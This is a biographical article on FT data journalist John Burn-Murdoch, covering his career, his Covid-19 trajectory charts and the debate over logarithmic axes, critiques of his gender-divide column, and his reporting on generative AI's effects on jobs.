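# John Burn-Murdoch: data journalist and chief data reporter at the Financial Times

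## Education, the Guardian and the first years at the Financial Times, to 2019

John Burn-Murdoch is a British data journalist and the chief data reporter of the Financial Times (FT). Many readers first came across him in 2020 through his charts of the Covid-19 pandemic. He is also known in the debate about artificial intelligence for gathering and charting evidence of its effects on jobs. He publishes this work in his weekly column, Data Points, and in The AI Shift, a newsletter he writes with the FT's employment columnist Sarah O'Connor (*FT launches new weekly newsletter*, InPublishing).

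Data journalism is reporting in which collecting, analysing and charting data is a main way of finding or telling the story. Where a health reporter might hear from a doctor that waiting times at one hospital have risen, a data journalist might download the waiting times for every hospital in the country, work out where they have risen most, and publish the comparison as a chart with a few hundred words of text. In *Data journalism by the numbers*, an episode of the It's All Journalism podcast from his earlier years at the FT, Burn-Murdoch described two kinds of data journalist. "Back-end" data journalists use a technical skill, such as statistics or image analysis, to find stories in data. "Front-end" data journalists may get the story from anywhere and use data, graphics and interactive pages to tell it. He thought data journalism differed less from other kinds of journalism than people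 supposed, and guessed that in about five years many data journalists would simply be digital journalists, though his own job title still includes the word "data".

### From Durham to the Guardian

He graduated from Durham University in 2011 with a BSc in geography, specialising in climate change, and took an MA in interactive journalism at City University in London in 2012. He joined the FT in late 2013 and completed an MSc in data science at the University of Dundee in 2014 while working at the paper. *John Burn-Murdoch receives honorary doctorate from City* (City St George's, 2023) lists all three degrees and their dates. He told the design magazine Dezeen in 2020 (*FT coronavirus updates "allow people to make an informed decision"*) that geography had introduced him to much of what he later did for a living, making graphics and working with data, though he did not know it at the time.

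Burn-Murdoch wrote for his university's newspaper and, according to Cardiff Metropolitan University (2022), began his career as a sports reporter on the Doncaster Free Press, a local paper in South Yorkshire. He moved into data journalism at the Guardian. He told It's All Journalism that he got work there after graduating, around the time of the riots that began in London in August 2011, and was placed with the paper's data team.

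Simon Rogers led that small team. He was a central figure on the Guardian's Datablog, and Bookreporter's *Simon Rogers* also credits him with a key part in Reading the Riots, the investigation into the causes of the 2011 disturbances. The team normally published three or four articles a day, each with charts or figures, and had to keep up with the news. Analysing data takes longer than ringing someone for a quote, so Burn-Murdoch learned to guess in the morning what politicians would be arguing about by the afternoon and to start collecting the numbers early. He was a student at City for part of this period, and one of his tutors remembered some tension between his coursework and the appeal of shifts on the Guardian's data desk.

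The order of his jobs between the Guardian and the FT is less certain. Ahmed (2022), in *FT's Burn-Murdoch to write weekly column*, lists the Guardian post, freelance work for the Telegraph, and a post as data journalist at Which?, the British consumer magazine, where he worked with the public services, investigations and statistics teams. Ahmed gives no dates, and Cardiff Metropolitan University says only that he worked at the Guardian and Which? "prior to" the FT. Zoomata, a website that covered a talk he gave in 2018, says he spent two years at the Guardian. Two years from August 2011 leaves only a few months before the FT hired him, so Which? was probably either a short job in 2013 or one that overlapped with Guardian shifts. His freelance work is also hard to date. City St George's mentions work experience at the Telegraph while he was a student, and an undated profile, the World Economic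 Forum's *John Burn-Murdoch*, calls him a freelance who had worked for both the Guardian and the FT, which may mean that he sold work to the FT before he joined its staff.

### Learning to code at the FT

He joined the FT as a data journalist on its interactive news team. Until then he had mostly made charts with off-the-shelf software, and he had done his analysis in spreadsheets such as Excel. In *Six questions with… John Burn-Murdoch*, a Visualising Data interview from about 2015, he said the developers in the FT newsroom teased him until he gave up spreadsheets.

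Burn-Murdoch gave a practical reason for switching from spreadsheets to R, a free programming language for statistics. A journalist working in a spreadsheet sorts columns, filters rows and builds summary tables to reach a figure, and the finished file holds little record of these steps. When a colleague asked Burn-Murdoch how he had got a number, he had to repeat every step by hand. He had to do the same when new data came out, following instructions he had written for himself. In R, the steps are lines of text in a script, so he could rerun them on new data in seconds and answer a colleague by reading the script through. This makes a newspaper's work more accurate as well as faster, because someone else can check it.

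Zoomata's report of a mid-2018 talk probably oversimplifies Burn-Murdoch's move into coding. It says he went in four years from never having written a line of code to writing little else, but he completed a master's degree in data science in 2014, the year that period began. He did move towards coding, though, and by 2015 he was advising others to learn to "scrape" the web, which means writing a program to collect information from web pages automatically.

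Burn-Murdoch used R for analysis and rough charts. For finished graphics he learned D3, a JavaScript library for drawing charts in a web browser. D3 gives the designer control over every line and label but requires much more code. In June 2018 he explained on Twitter that he used ggplot, R's best-known charting package, while he was still exploring the data and might change the type of chart halfway through. He said he used D3 for anything interactive or animated and for designs that no standard chart type could supply. He was also trying to make ggplot produce charts in the FT's fonts and style fast enough for daily news, and at his talk he showed what he called his third concerted attempt.

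Most FT charts needed none of this. Any journalist in the newsroom could make a bar or line chart in under a minute with a tool named FastCharts, which returned an error message if the result would be a bad chart. For same-day graphics, the data team kept a set of D3 templates. Custom work was the last resort because it was the slowest and hardest option. Walters (2021), in *Conversation with John Burn-Murdoch*, reports that by early 2021 the team numbered about twenty, half of them developers, designers and statistics staff. The rest were people who made quick graphics, people who built large or specialised ones such as detailed maps, and "Jacks-of-all-trades", including Burn-Murdoch, who found data, made charts and wrote articles.

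The templates followed the Visual Vocabulary, a wall chart that Alan Smith, the FT's data visualisation editor, had developed. It sorts chart types by the relationship the journalist wants to show. A journalist writing about a trade surplus that turns into a deficit would look under "deviation" and find bars that extend either side of a zero line, and one examining whether income and life expectancy are related would find the scatterplot. Burn-Murdoch described it to his audience in 2018 as a "thinking and planning device". It helped the data team discuss the options with editors who were not used to data, and served as a reminder to the newsroom that the team made editorial decisions as well as drawing charts on request.

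A few years after his MA, Burn-Murdoch returned to City as a visiting lecturer. His subjects included story development, web scraping, data cleaning and digital map-making. By January 2021 he was also a visiting lecturer at the London School of Economics, according to RStudio's *John Burn-Murdoch* (2021), and by 2023 he was a senior visiting fellow there.

### Questions first, and titles that answer them

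His advice to beginners starts with the work that comes before coding. He told Visualising Data that a large, detailed dataset is almost a hindrance to a data journalist, who then has to work out what to look for, and that this search wastes more time than any other stage. He would rather have a question and no data. Once he has the data, he looks at both the totals and single rows, since the story may be in either. He distrusts all of it, and checks whether an empty cell means zero or a missing figure, and whether datasets he has joined define their terms in the same way.

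If the work begins with a question, the chart's title can give the answer. In 2018 he gave the example of a chart of life expectancy in Blackpool, a seaside resort in north-west England. He preferred a title that began "Boys born in Blackpool can expect to live just 74 years" and went on to rank that figure as the second lowest in the UK. The comparison shows readers why the number matters, whereas the obvious title, "Life expectancy in Blackpool", would leave them to find out what is interesting about the chart. The longer title also works when somebody shares the chart without the article. He said that writing a good title could take almost as long as handling the data. The FT later brought subeditors and headline specialists into the data team to help.

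He still held to the rule in 2025, when he defended it with research in a webinar described in GIJN's *From Data to Storytelling*. In one study, participants saw the same data in four forms, from a bare chart to a paragraph of text. They liked the bare chart least and preferred a version with a strong title and several explanatory notes. In another, which tracked eye movements, readers looked first at the title, then at the axes, and then at the data. When asked afterwards what they remembered, more of them mentioned the title and the notes.

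These findings support the claim that readers notice and remember titles. They are weaker evidence that readers come away with a correct understanding. If people remember the title better than the line beneath it, a title that overstates the finding will do more harm than a dull one. The Blackpool title also presents only one of several possible readings. The same figures might show life expectancy rising over twenty years, and a title about that would leave a different impression. The rule therefore works only as well as the checking done beforehand. Burn-Murdoch seems to accept this. He likes a remark by Hans Rosling, the Swedish statistician known for his animated charts, that a data journalist should resemble a tabloid at the front and an academy of science at the back.

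Burn-Murdoch prefers plain graphics, and told Walters that the FT's charts should hold no more information than they need. He said that other designers warmly praised the elaborate charts his team sometimes made but almost no one else responded to them, while a clear line chart could be useful to hundreds of thousands of people.

### Ebola, lifts and an Italian election

Burn-Murdoch told Walters that one of his first sizeable pieces of work for the FT was on the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. He did not describe what he made, but he recalled that contacts from Liberia began to reappear in his address book at the start of 2020.

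One FT graphic, meant to be fun, showed the speed of lifts in skyscrapers, with animated lifts that raced up and down their buildings for as long as the reader stayed on the page. Burn-Murdoch worried about whether this suited the paper. The team gave the drawings a high finish and ran them beside a reported article on the lift industry by Tanya Powley, then the manufacturing correspondent. Around the same time, he began designing for phones before desktop screens. He said about 40 per cent of FT readers were reaching stories in a way that hid any graphic not built to adapt to their screen, and another 10 per cent saw the graphics on a phone or tablet.

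After Italy's 2018 election, Burn-Murdoch scraped the results overnight from a government website that had gone live only that day, and the FT ran a map of them in the next morning's paper. He wanted journalists at rival papers to wake up, think about the map they would like to make, and find that the FT had already published it.

### Blackpool and California

The reporting that won him his first major prize was also set in Blackpool. "On the Edge" appeared in the FT in November 2017, and a discussion on the web forum MetaFilter, *The other day, I sat on the beach, had a few cans* (2017), was quoting it by the 16th. O'Connor reported it, Burn-Murdoch handled the data and Christopher Nunn took the photographs. It examined the links between poverty, mental health and the local economy in a town left behind by growth elsewhere in Britain. In one passage, the town's director of public health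 talks for half an hour about jobs and a new supermarket before noticing that he has not mentioned health services. He says that 80 per cent of health is decided outside them.

On 25 June 2018 the article won the Orwell Prize for Exposing Britain's Social Evils, one of three £3,000 awards for political writing that year. The Orwell Foundation's *Winners of the Orwell Prize 2018 Revealed* (2018) praises its "spreadsheet-and-shoeleather" approach. According to the foundation's page on the winner, Nick Timmins, one of the judges, admired how the article set one seaside town's problems "in a far wider context". Providing that context required data, because interviews can show how life feels in Blackpool but not whether the town is unusual compared with other places.

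The comparison also partly answers a complaint about this kind of journalism. The Spectator's *In defence of Blackpool* mocks the FT for a "seemingly annual trip" in which a reporter takes the train from London and gets bemused locals to run the town down. It does not name "On the Edge", and mocking the interviews does not refute the statistics.

Neil Lee, an economic geographer at the LSE, soon tested part of the article's theme in a study of antidepressant prescriptions in England, which had risen by nearly 50 per cent between 2010 and 2016. *The psychological cost of labour market change* (Lee, 2018) cites O'Connor's report as background and compares changes in prescribing with other changes in each local authority from 2010 to 2015. The unemployment rate had no clear effect of its own. Prescriptions rose more where the government had put more people through work capability assessments,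 which decide whether someone is too ill to work. They also rose with self-employment, especially where unemployment was high. Lee concluded from these early results that simple economic decline was not the explanation, and warned that the figures could not separate real anxiety from a change in how doctors prescribe. His findings fit the article's view that work and welfare affect mental health, but the connection is less direct than a picture of a declining town suggests.

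Burn-Murdoch was in the San Francisco area in the week of the prize. The FT had lent him from its London office to work on geographical inequality and bias in artificial intelligence. During this stay he gave the talk that Zoomata covered, in which he told about fifty members of a local group of D3 users how the FT made its charts.

No article on either subject can be traced to his months in California, though he may well have published some, since newspaper articles seldom record where their author was living. AI had not become one of his regular subjects by January 2021, when an RStudio profile listed his subjects outside the pandemic as politics, economics, climate change and sport.

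## The Covid-19 trajectory charts, 2020 and 2021

The FT first treated the new coronavirus as an ordinary foreign story. In January 2020 its world news editors wanted a page to track an epidemic in China, and the data team gave them a table and a world map of cases. Burn-Murdoch told Walters that the team did not think much beyond that until the first week of March, when everyone began staying later each evening to handle requests for data and charts.

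On about 10 March a news reporter emailed Burn-Murdoch to ask for daily case figures for Italy, then the focus of the world's attention. According to the trade publication Press Gazette, she wanted to see how the UK and Spain compared. He drew a rough chart in R the same day. He showed the sketch and her email in *Reporting on and visualising the pandemic*, a talk he gave on 21 January 2021 for RStudio, which makes software for R users. The chart the FT published on about 12 March had almost the same lines and axes as the sketch. Apart from the FT's house style, most of what he added was text. The title said that most Western countries were on the same path and that Hong Kong and Singapore had slowed the spread, and short notes beside the lines explained what they showed.

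Burn-Murdoch expected the chart to run once, but readers wanted a new one every night. "We accidentally created a product," he told Dezeen. For the first couple of weeks he drew each update in R and spent half an hour to an hour moving labels by hand in Adobe Illustrator. He then rebuilt the charts in D3, so that the code placed the labels and a single button exported every size he needed.

The FT removed the paywall from the page, and on 23 March Burn-Murdoch announced on Twitter that anyone could read it. By early April it was the most-viewed article ever on the FT's website. He asked readers what they thought of the charts and received hundreds of messages a day, so he set up an email address that he shared with two other journalists. Some readers complained, and others sent story ideas or data for countries the FT had not yet included.

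A team made the interactive version of the charts that the FT added on 6 May, although many people thought of the charts as Burn-Murdoch's. The Financial Times' *Coronavirus tracked* (2020) credits him alongside the developers Cale Tilford, Ændra Rininsland and Joanna S Kao and the designer Caroline Nevitt. Brooke Fox reported on the United States and Martin Stabe edited the page.

### How the chart works

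Italy's outbreak began before Britain's, so a reader could not easily tell from a chart with ordinary dates whether Britain was following Italy's path. Burn-Murdoch therefore counted days from each country's 100th confirmed case, which lined up Italy's tenth day with Britain's. Many charts of deaths in this period started at the tenth death. The design studio Stamen, looking back in *Visualizing the pulse of a pandemic*, calls the choice of starting point a bit subjective.

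The vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. Going from 100 to 200 cases takes up as much height as going from 10,000 to 20,000. If an outbreak starts at 100 cases and doubles every three days, the total after *t* days is 100 × 2^(t/3), which passes 100,000 in a month. The table gives the height of the line on two charts, each 10 centimetres tall.

| Day | Total cases | Height on a linear axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
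|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 cm | 0 cm |
| 6 | 400 | 0.04 cm | 2 cm |
| 15 | 3,200 | 0.3 cm | 5 cm |
| 24 | 25,600 | 2.5 cm | 8 cm |
| 27 | 51,200 | 5 cm | 9 cm |
| 30 | 102,400 | 10 cm | 10 cm |

On the linear axis the line lies almost flat for two weeks and then shoots up, covering half its height in the last three days. On the logarithmic axis it climbs one centimetre every three days, in a straight line. If people start to stay at home and cases double only every six days from day 15, the total still reaches about 18,000 by day 30, and the line on the linear axis still gets steeper every day. On the logarithmic axis the line bends at day 15 and continues at half its earlier slope, so the reader can see that the spread has slowed.

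Burn-Murdoch used the logarithmic scale mainly because it shows exponential growth as a straight line. People already assumed that cases would rise faster and faster, and he did not want to take up readers' attention with that. With straight lines, readers could see that the virus was spreading more quickly in Spain than in France, or extend a line by eye to estimate the next week's total.

Faint reference lines helped readers judge the slopes. Roger Beecham, a data visualisation researcher, noted in *Covid-19* (2020), on a University of Leeds blog, that the FT's chart had lines for deaths that doubled every day, every week and every month. In the example above, the outbreak has about 500 cases after a week. An outbreak that doubled daily would have 12,800 and one that doubled weekly would have 200, so the country's line would run between those two guides.

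Within a couple of weeks the question had changed from how far each country was behind Italy to whether its outbreak was slowing. A cumulative total cannot fall, so at the end of March Burn-Murdoch began to lead with new cases and new deaths. He also kept the old charts because many readers had grown used to them and asked for them back.

Daily figures are very uneven, partly because officials report late over weekends. The FT smoothed them with a seven-day rolling average, which replaces each day's figure with the average of the latest seven. But the average lags behind a growing outbreak. If daily deaths are doubling every three days, it is a little over half of the latest day's figure, so the FT's charts did not match the numbers in its headlines. Burn-Murdoch tried a smoothing spline, a flexible curve that ends closer to the last recorded point, and published a long explanation of the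 change. Some data scientists liked it. Other readers, including an epidemiologist working on vaccines, told him that the public would find an average easier to understand. On 8 April he announced that the FT had gone back to the average.

### Misreading the logarithmic scale

Burn-Murdoch immediately received many complaints about the chart's logarithmic vertical axis. Some people did not understand it, and others did but thought he had explained it badly. He posted an explanation in the same Twitter thread, and the FT made a video that readers began sending to one another. In his talk he showed that worldwide Google searches for "log scale" reached a five-year peak on about 22 March 2020, and suggested that the spread of such charts, along with the FT's explanations, had taught many people what the scale was. The New York Times had published its own explanation on 20 March, so the FT can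 take only part of the credit. People who looked up the term may also still have misread the charts.

In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) tested how well people read linear and logarithmic graphs. They recruited 2,074 US residents online and randomly gave each person one of two graphs of total American Covid-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. Both graphs came from the website Worldometers and differed only in scale, one linear and the other logarithmic. The researchers then asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. About 84 per cent of the linear group answered correctly, but only 41 per cent of the logarithmic group did, which is worse than guessing, probably because the logarithmic line was already flattening while the number of new deaths was still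 growing. On a similar question about an invented disease, the gap was wider, at about 92 per cent to 10 per cent.

The logarithmic group's predictions were also less accurate. On average, its members expected 71,250 deaths by 25 April, while the linear group expected 63,429. The actual figure was 54,256. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers.

Romano and colleagues also argue that the scale changed people's attitudes to policy, but their evidence is weaker. In a simple comparison, the groups did not differ clearly on closing businesses, how long to keep them closed, wearing masks or paying a tax to supply masks. Differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, such as how worried people were. People gave those answers after seeing the graph, which may have affected what they said, so the adjustment itself could have produced the differences.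 A Canadian experiment by Sevi and colleagues found that the scale had no effect on support for confinement.

The experiment is also an imperfect test of the FT's chart. Its main graph had one line, and the questions were about the size of an increase, which a linear axis shows directly. The FT's chart had many lines and was for comparing rates of growth. Readers raised these points in response to the researchers' summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020). The researchers agreed that a logarithmic chart might do better with other questions or with several countries, but asked how anyone could be said to understand such a chart if they could not read a single line on it. Their reply is reasonable, because many people must have used the FT's charts to see how many were dying as well as how fast the number was growing.

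Other critics thought the scale made the pandemic look less serious. In *Coronametrics 101*, an April 2020 World Bank blog article, Adam Wagstaff plotted daily deaths in Italy and the United States on linear and logarithmic axes and found that the logarithmic axis made the gap between them after day 30 look much smaller than it was. Some people on Twitter suspected that the FT was playing down the outbreak for political reasons. Burn-Murdoch regarded the axis as a technical choice, but he had also considered how it would make people feel. In the World Economic Forum's *A data visualization expert answers 5 key questions on coronavirus graphics*, he says he wanted to convey how serious things were without causing panic. He later accepted that it was not unreasonable to object to the tone a scale gives a chart.

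The interactive version let readers switch between logarithmic and linear scales. Romano and colleagues wanted newspapers to use a linear scale by default, or at least to show both. In November 2020 the FT still used the logarithmic scale by default and offered the linear one as an option.

### Population and testing

Wagstaff also objected that the FT compared numbers of deaths without adjusting for population. On his maps, Brazil and the United States looked badly hit when measured by total deaths but fairly typical by deaths per 100,000 people, a measure that made Iceland and Ireland look worse.

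Burn-Murdoch called the decision not to adjust for population a judgement call. He argued that a country's population does not limit how fast a virus spreads in the early weeks, and that per-capita figures would rank a very small country with a few infections above a large one that was struggling to contain its outbreak. The logarithmic axis helps his case, because dividing all of a country's figures by the same population moves its line up or down without changing its shape, so the growth rate looks the same either way.

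His argument is convincing for growth rates but not for the damage an outbreak does, because a thousand deaths are a far heavier burden for Belgium than for the United States. The common starting point is also less fair than it looks, because 100 cases in Luxembourg are a much more widespread outbreak than 100 cases in China. The FT added a per-head option to the interactive charts in May 2020, and by February 2021 its *Coronavirus tracked* showed deaths per 100,000 people by calendar date. By then nearly every country had a large outbreak, and the number of days since the 100th case was no longer very informative.

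He largely accepted the objection about testing. A country that tests more people finds more cases, so two countries' lines may differ because of testing rather than the virus. His charts labelled the figures as confirmed cases, and he gave more space to deaths, which depend less on testing. But some countries counted only hospital deaths while others included care homes, and France and the UK changed their rules during the epidemic. Spain's figures became so hard to compare with its earlier ones that the FT removed them from the chart for several weeks.

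Burn-Murdoch also became more cautious about explaining the lines. He had marked the date of each country's lockdown on the charts, with a warning that any effect on deaths would take two weeks or more to appear. In May he told Dezeen that he had made some confident statements about trends that looked much less clear a few weeks later. In Sweden, for example, people had socialised less without a national lockdown, which made it harder to say what lockdowns had achieved elsewhere.

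### Excess deaths, intensive care and vaccines

The FT next counted deaths from all causes to estimate excess deaths, the number above what is normal for the time of year. *Global coronavirus death toll could be 60% higher than reported*, published on 26 April 2020, took all deaths in 14 countries during the weeks of each outbreak and subtracted the average for the same weeks of 2015 to 2019. It found 122,000 excess deaths, compared with 77,000 official Covid-19 deaths for the same places and periods.

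The gap between reported Covid-19 deaths and excess deaths was widest where testing was scarce. Officials in Guayas, a province of Ecuador, reported 245 Covid-19 deaths between 1 March and 15 April, but about 10,200 more people died than in the same period of a typical year. David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, told the FT that deaths from all causes gave "the only unbiased comparison" between countries.

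The 60 per cent in the headline is less certain. The journalists multiplied the official world total of 201,000 deaths by the ratio they had found in the 14 countries to get 318,000, but nobody knew whether other countries were undercounting deaths at the same rate. Excess deaths also include people who died of other illnesses after avoiding hospital, and the total is lowered by the road deaths that lockdown prevented. The journalists pointed out, though, that the excess was greatest in the places with the worst outbreaks, as would be expected if the virus had caused most of it. Burn-Murdoch compiled the data with seven colleagues, including Chris Giles, Valentina Romei and Aleksandra Wiśniewska, and the FT put the whole dataset online for anyone to use.

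In the winter of 2020–21 he used a similar comparison against the claim that Covid-19 was no worse than a bad flu season. An animated chart showed the number of patients in intensive care in London each winter. The number had stayed below about 750 in earlier years but climbed past 1,200 that winter. Because the chart counted all patients, whatever their illness, it also countered the claim that cases were rising only because of more testing. According to Burn-Murdoch, more than 10 million people saw the animation on Twitter, far more than had seen any other FT chart on social media that year.

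The team began tracking vaccinations in January 2021, first with a bar chart of the share of each country's population that had received a dose. By the summer the Delta variant was spreading in Britain, and on 23 July Burn-Murdoch and Oliver Barnes published "Why are fully vaccinated people testing positive for Covid?" Part of the answer is arithmetic. If 900 of 1,000 people are vaccinated, and the vaccine cuts the risk of infection from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the virus will infect 18 vaccinated people and only 10 unvaccinated ones, even though the vaccine works well. The Royal Statistical Society's *Statistical Excellence in Journalism Awards* (2022) gave the article a prize for explaining the facts.

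The year before, the same society had given that prize to twelve members of the FT's data team, including Burn-Murdoch, for "Covid-19: The global crisis — in data". The Royal Statistical Society's *Statistical Excellence in Journalism Awards 2021 winners* (2021) also lists him as highly commended for coronavirus reporting, a category won by the BBC radio programme *More or Less*.

### Charts for people who do not read charts

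Before the pandemic, tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand people might see one of Burn-Murdoch's charts. In March 2020 the number rose to millions, many of whom had avoided charts since school. In the RStudio talk, he said he had tended to think of chart-making as a list of technical tasks, as though readers would check the result with a ruler and protractor. He now thought they were more like a cinema audience expecting a story. Most would take in only the title and the general direction of the lines, which gave him another reason to keep to his rule about titles.

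He took the blame when readers were confused. He said a chart should be explained where people came across it, since few would look for an explanation published elsewhere days later. He advised other designers to ask for criticism and to keep discussing their charts after publishing. He would choose a simpler method over a slightly more accurate one that lost many readers, as he had with the rolling average. He recommended using animation only occasionally, for surprises like the one in the intensive care chart.

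The Romano experiment shows a weakness in his reliance on feedback. The people who complained to him about the logarithmic axis knew they were confused, but the people in the experiment who misread it were about as confident as those who had the easier graph. Readers like them would have had no reason to write to the FT. To find them, a newspaper would have to show people a chart before publication and ask them what it means.

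## The weekly column and his first articles on generative AI, 2022 to September 2025

After two years of writing mostly about the pandemic, Burn-Murdoch began Data Points, a weekly column in which he could choose his own subjects. Ahmed reported its start on 29 April 2022 and called him a data journalist, as did Press Gazette that December. City St George's called him chief data reporter in July 2023, so the FT probably promoted him between December 2022 and July 2023, though outsiders may have kept using his old title for a while.

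A Data Points column usually charts the main results of one or two new studies, or of his own analysis, and builds an argument on them. At the British Journalism Awards in December 2022 he said that journalists often wait for someone to tell them what is happening, whereas his own approach was "trying to work out what is happening myself". The column gives him more room for opinion than the Covid-19 charts did but little space to explain his methods, which has sometimes caused problems.

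He won the specialist journalism prize at those awards for three articles about British health, including "Chronic illness makes UK workforce the sickest in developed world". According to Press Gazette, the judges called him a "great communicator who creates powerful narratives". The Wincott Foundation, which gives prizes for financial journalism, then chose him from 47 entrants as its Journalist of the Year for 2022. Major (2023) says in *John Burn-Murdoch of the FT named Journalist of the Year* that the judges admired his use of data on climate change and on inequality in the US and UK.

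Cardiff Metropolitan University gave him an honorary doctorate in July 2022, mainly for his work on Covid-19. He told the university that he had been unable to attend his undergraduate graduation. City gave him a second honorary doctorate a year later.

### The political gap between young men and women

In January 2024 Burn-Murdoch published "A new global gender divide is emerging", a column arguing that young women and men were moving apart politically in several countries. For the US he used Gallup surveys that ask people whether they are liberal or conservative. He wrote that women aged 18 to 30 were 30 percentage points more liberal than men of the same age, and that the gap had opened in six years.

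To measure such a gap, a researcher subtracts the percentage of conservatives from the percentage of liberals for each sex and compares the two results. Good Authority, a political science website, did this with the 2020 American National Election Study. Among men aged 18 to 29, 36 per cent called themselves liberal and 27 per cent conservative, a balance of +9. The balance for women was +21, so the gap was 12 points, well below 30.

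In *Is the Ideology Gap Growing?*, the data scientist Allen Downey tried to reproduce the chart with the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. He found that women under 30 were more liberal than men by 5 to 10 points and had been since the 1990s. Only the figures for 2022 suggested that the gap was widening. That year's survey weights, which correct for over- and under-represented groups, shifted the result for young men by almost 30 points. Downey thought this was an error and left the year out. Because leaving it out could hide a gap that had just opened, he looked for other evidence.

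In *Political Alignment, Affiliation, and Attitudes* (2024), Downey found that young women had leaned more towards the Democrats than young men by almost 20 points in the 1990s, but by only 5 to 10 points in recent years. On the 15 survey questions that he found best separated liberals from conservatives, young men gave slightly more conservative answers than young women, and the difference had hardly changed since 1974. A week later, *The Political Gender Gap is Not Growing* (Downey, 2024) added the American National Election Studies and Ryan Burge's analysis of the Cooperative Election Study. Neither showed a growing gap.

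Burn-Murdoch answered some of these points on Twitter, explaining that he had used Gallup's figures where they existed and the General Social Survey for earlier years. He had also subtracted the trend in the whole population from every line, which the chart mentioned only in a note. If the liberal balance rises by 3 points among young men and by 5 points among everyone, the young men's line falls by 2 points, although more of them are calling themselves liberal. Downey objected that readers would think young men had become more conservative when they had become more liberal, but a little more slowly than the country as a whole. The adjustment cannot have created the gap between the lines, because it subtracts the same amount from both.

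Burn-Murdoch's main defence was that Gallup interviews more people. Downey accepted that a larger sample gives a smoother line but said it could not explain why only Gallup's line had a strong trend. The defence is especially weak against the Cooperative Election Study, which questions tens of thousands of people. Downey was less convincing when he argued that a 20-point change in ten years was implausible because an age group's membership changes slowly. Over ten years, most people in a group aged 18 to 30 grow too old for it and are replaced by younger people. Downey did not have Gallup's data, so he could not find out why the surveys disagreed, and he tested only the American part of a chart that also covered other countries.

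Good Authority also questioned what the chart measured. People can call themselves liberal without holding more liberal views than before. The political scientist Tom Wood compared men's and women's views on many issues and found an average difference of about 5 points among young people, no larger than among older people. A change in labels may still affect whom people vote for or marry. But the American evidence does not support the conclusion many readers probably drew from the chart, that young men and women had come to disagree about most things.

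### Freelancers and consultants

In November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Burn-Murdoch wrote a column about how generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, was affecting white-collar work. He had earlier worked on bias in AI during his 2018 stay in California. He based the column on two studies and summarised it in a Twitter thread, which *The more multi-faceted your job, the less risk of it being automated* reproduces.

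In the first study, the business researchers Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou looked at Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They compared people in occupations that ChatGPT could easily affect, such as writing, with people in less affected ones, before and after ChatGPT's launch. The affected freelancers' monthly jobs fell by about 2 per cent relative to the others, and their monthly earnings by about 5 per cent. Burn-Murdoch inferred from the larger fall in earnings that AI was taking away some work and lowering the value of the rest. Freelancers with the best records lost as much as anyone else. His summary, that freelancers "earned much less", was strong for a fall of 5 per cent, though the fall had happened within months.

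The second was an experiment at Boston Consulting Group by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and colleagues. They gave a random selection of 758 consultants access to GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. On routine consulting tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work that assessors rated 40 per cent higher in quality. The weaker consultants gained most. Burn-Murdoch's explanation was that language models are "excellent regurgitators and summarisers of existing knowledge", so they have less to offer someone who already has the knowledge.

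The researchers had also designed a task that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. The consultants had to interpret figures that could be understood only by reading interview notes carefully. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those working alone. Burn-Murdoch reported that two kinds of user avoided being misled. "Cyborgs" checked and reshaped the model's answers throughout, while "centaurs" gave it the simple parts and did the interpretation themselves. This part of the evidence is weaker because the consultants chose their own way of working, and the more careful ones may have done well because of their care rather than their method.

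He drew three conclusions:

- The effect of generative AI on jobs would depend heavily on regulation, since online freelancing has almost none.
- People with varied jobs were safer than people who did one narrow task for many clients, however well they did it.
- Workers should treat AI as an extension of themselves and check what it produced.

He added that online freelancing was an unusual labour market and did not represent most knowledge work. This caveat especially weakens his first conclusion. Neither study compared places with different rules, and freelancers differ from employees in many other ways; for example, a client can stop hiring a freelancer without making anyone redundant.

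The technology in the column soon became outdated. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of American payrolls, notes that AI systems solved 4.4 per cent of the problems in a standard software-engineering test in 2023 and 71.7 per cent a year later. The consultants' failures with GPT-4 are therefore weak evidence of which tasks later models get wrong, and a model that fixes faults in unfamiliar software does more than summarise existing knowledge.

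### Messy jobs

Burn-Murdoch returned to his second conclusion in a Financial Times column written in about spring 2025, asking why AI could pass hard exams yet had caused little visible disruption to employment. He compared recent job numbers with earlier trends in American occupations that researchers considered at especially high risk of automation. Language models could in principle do nearly all the daily tasks of accounting clerks, insurance underwriters, travel agents and legal secretaries, but employment in these jobs had stayed within its usual range. The exceptions were writers and software developers, whose numbers had dropped sharply below trend in two years.

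He found an explanation in new research by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR had found that a model's chance of completing a task depended less on how intellectually hard a person would find it than on how long it would take that person and how "messy" it was. In a messy task, the goal may change or information may arrive from several directions at once, as often happens in a travel agent's work. Burn-Murdoch thought programmers and writers often worked through one clearly defined assignment at a time, and many were freelancers, whom a company could replace without going through its personnel department. He observed that a columnist who writes code to analyse data and turns the results into an article of fixed length fitted this description rather well.

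He expected the protection to be temporary because METR had found that models were improving on messy tasks too. He guessed that it would last another year or two for administrative assistants.

Several readers thought his chart, which set employment in May 2023 at 100, used a misleading starting point. One pointed out that the number of writers had still risen over five and ten years, so the drop might only be the end of a pandemic hiring boom. Another said software companies had likewise hired too many developers, then laid them off in 2022 and 2023. Burn-Murdoch had tried to rule out a general slump by showing that other jobs in computing, publishing and marketing had not fallen in the same way, but this would not rule out a boom and bust limited to developers.

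### "Is AI killing graduate jobs?"

On 24 July 2025 the FT published a longer analysis by Clara Murray, Delphine Strauss, Sarah Lim and Burn-Murdoch, based on job advertisements collected by the search site Adzuna. According to Slashdot's summary, *Graduate Job Postings Plummet, But AI May Not Be the Primary Culprit*, advertisements for entry-level jobs requiring a degree had fallen by nearly two-thirds in the UK and by 43 per cent in the US since ChatGPT's launch.

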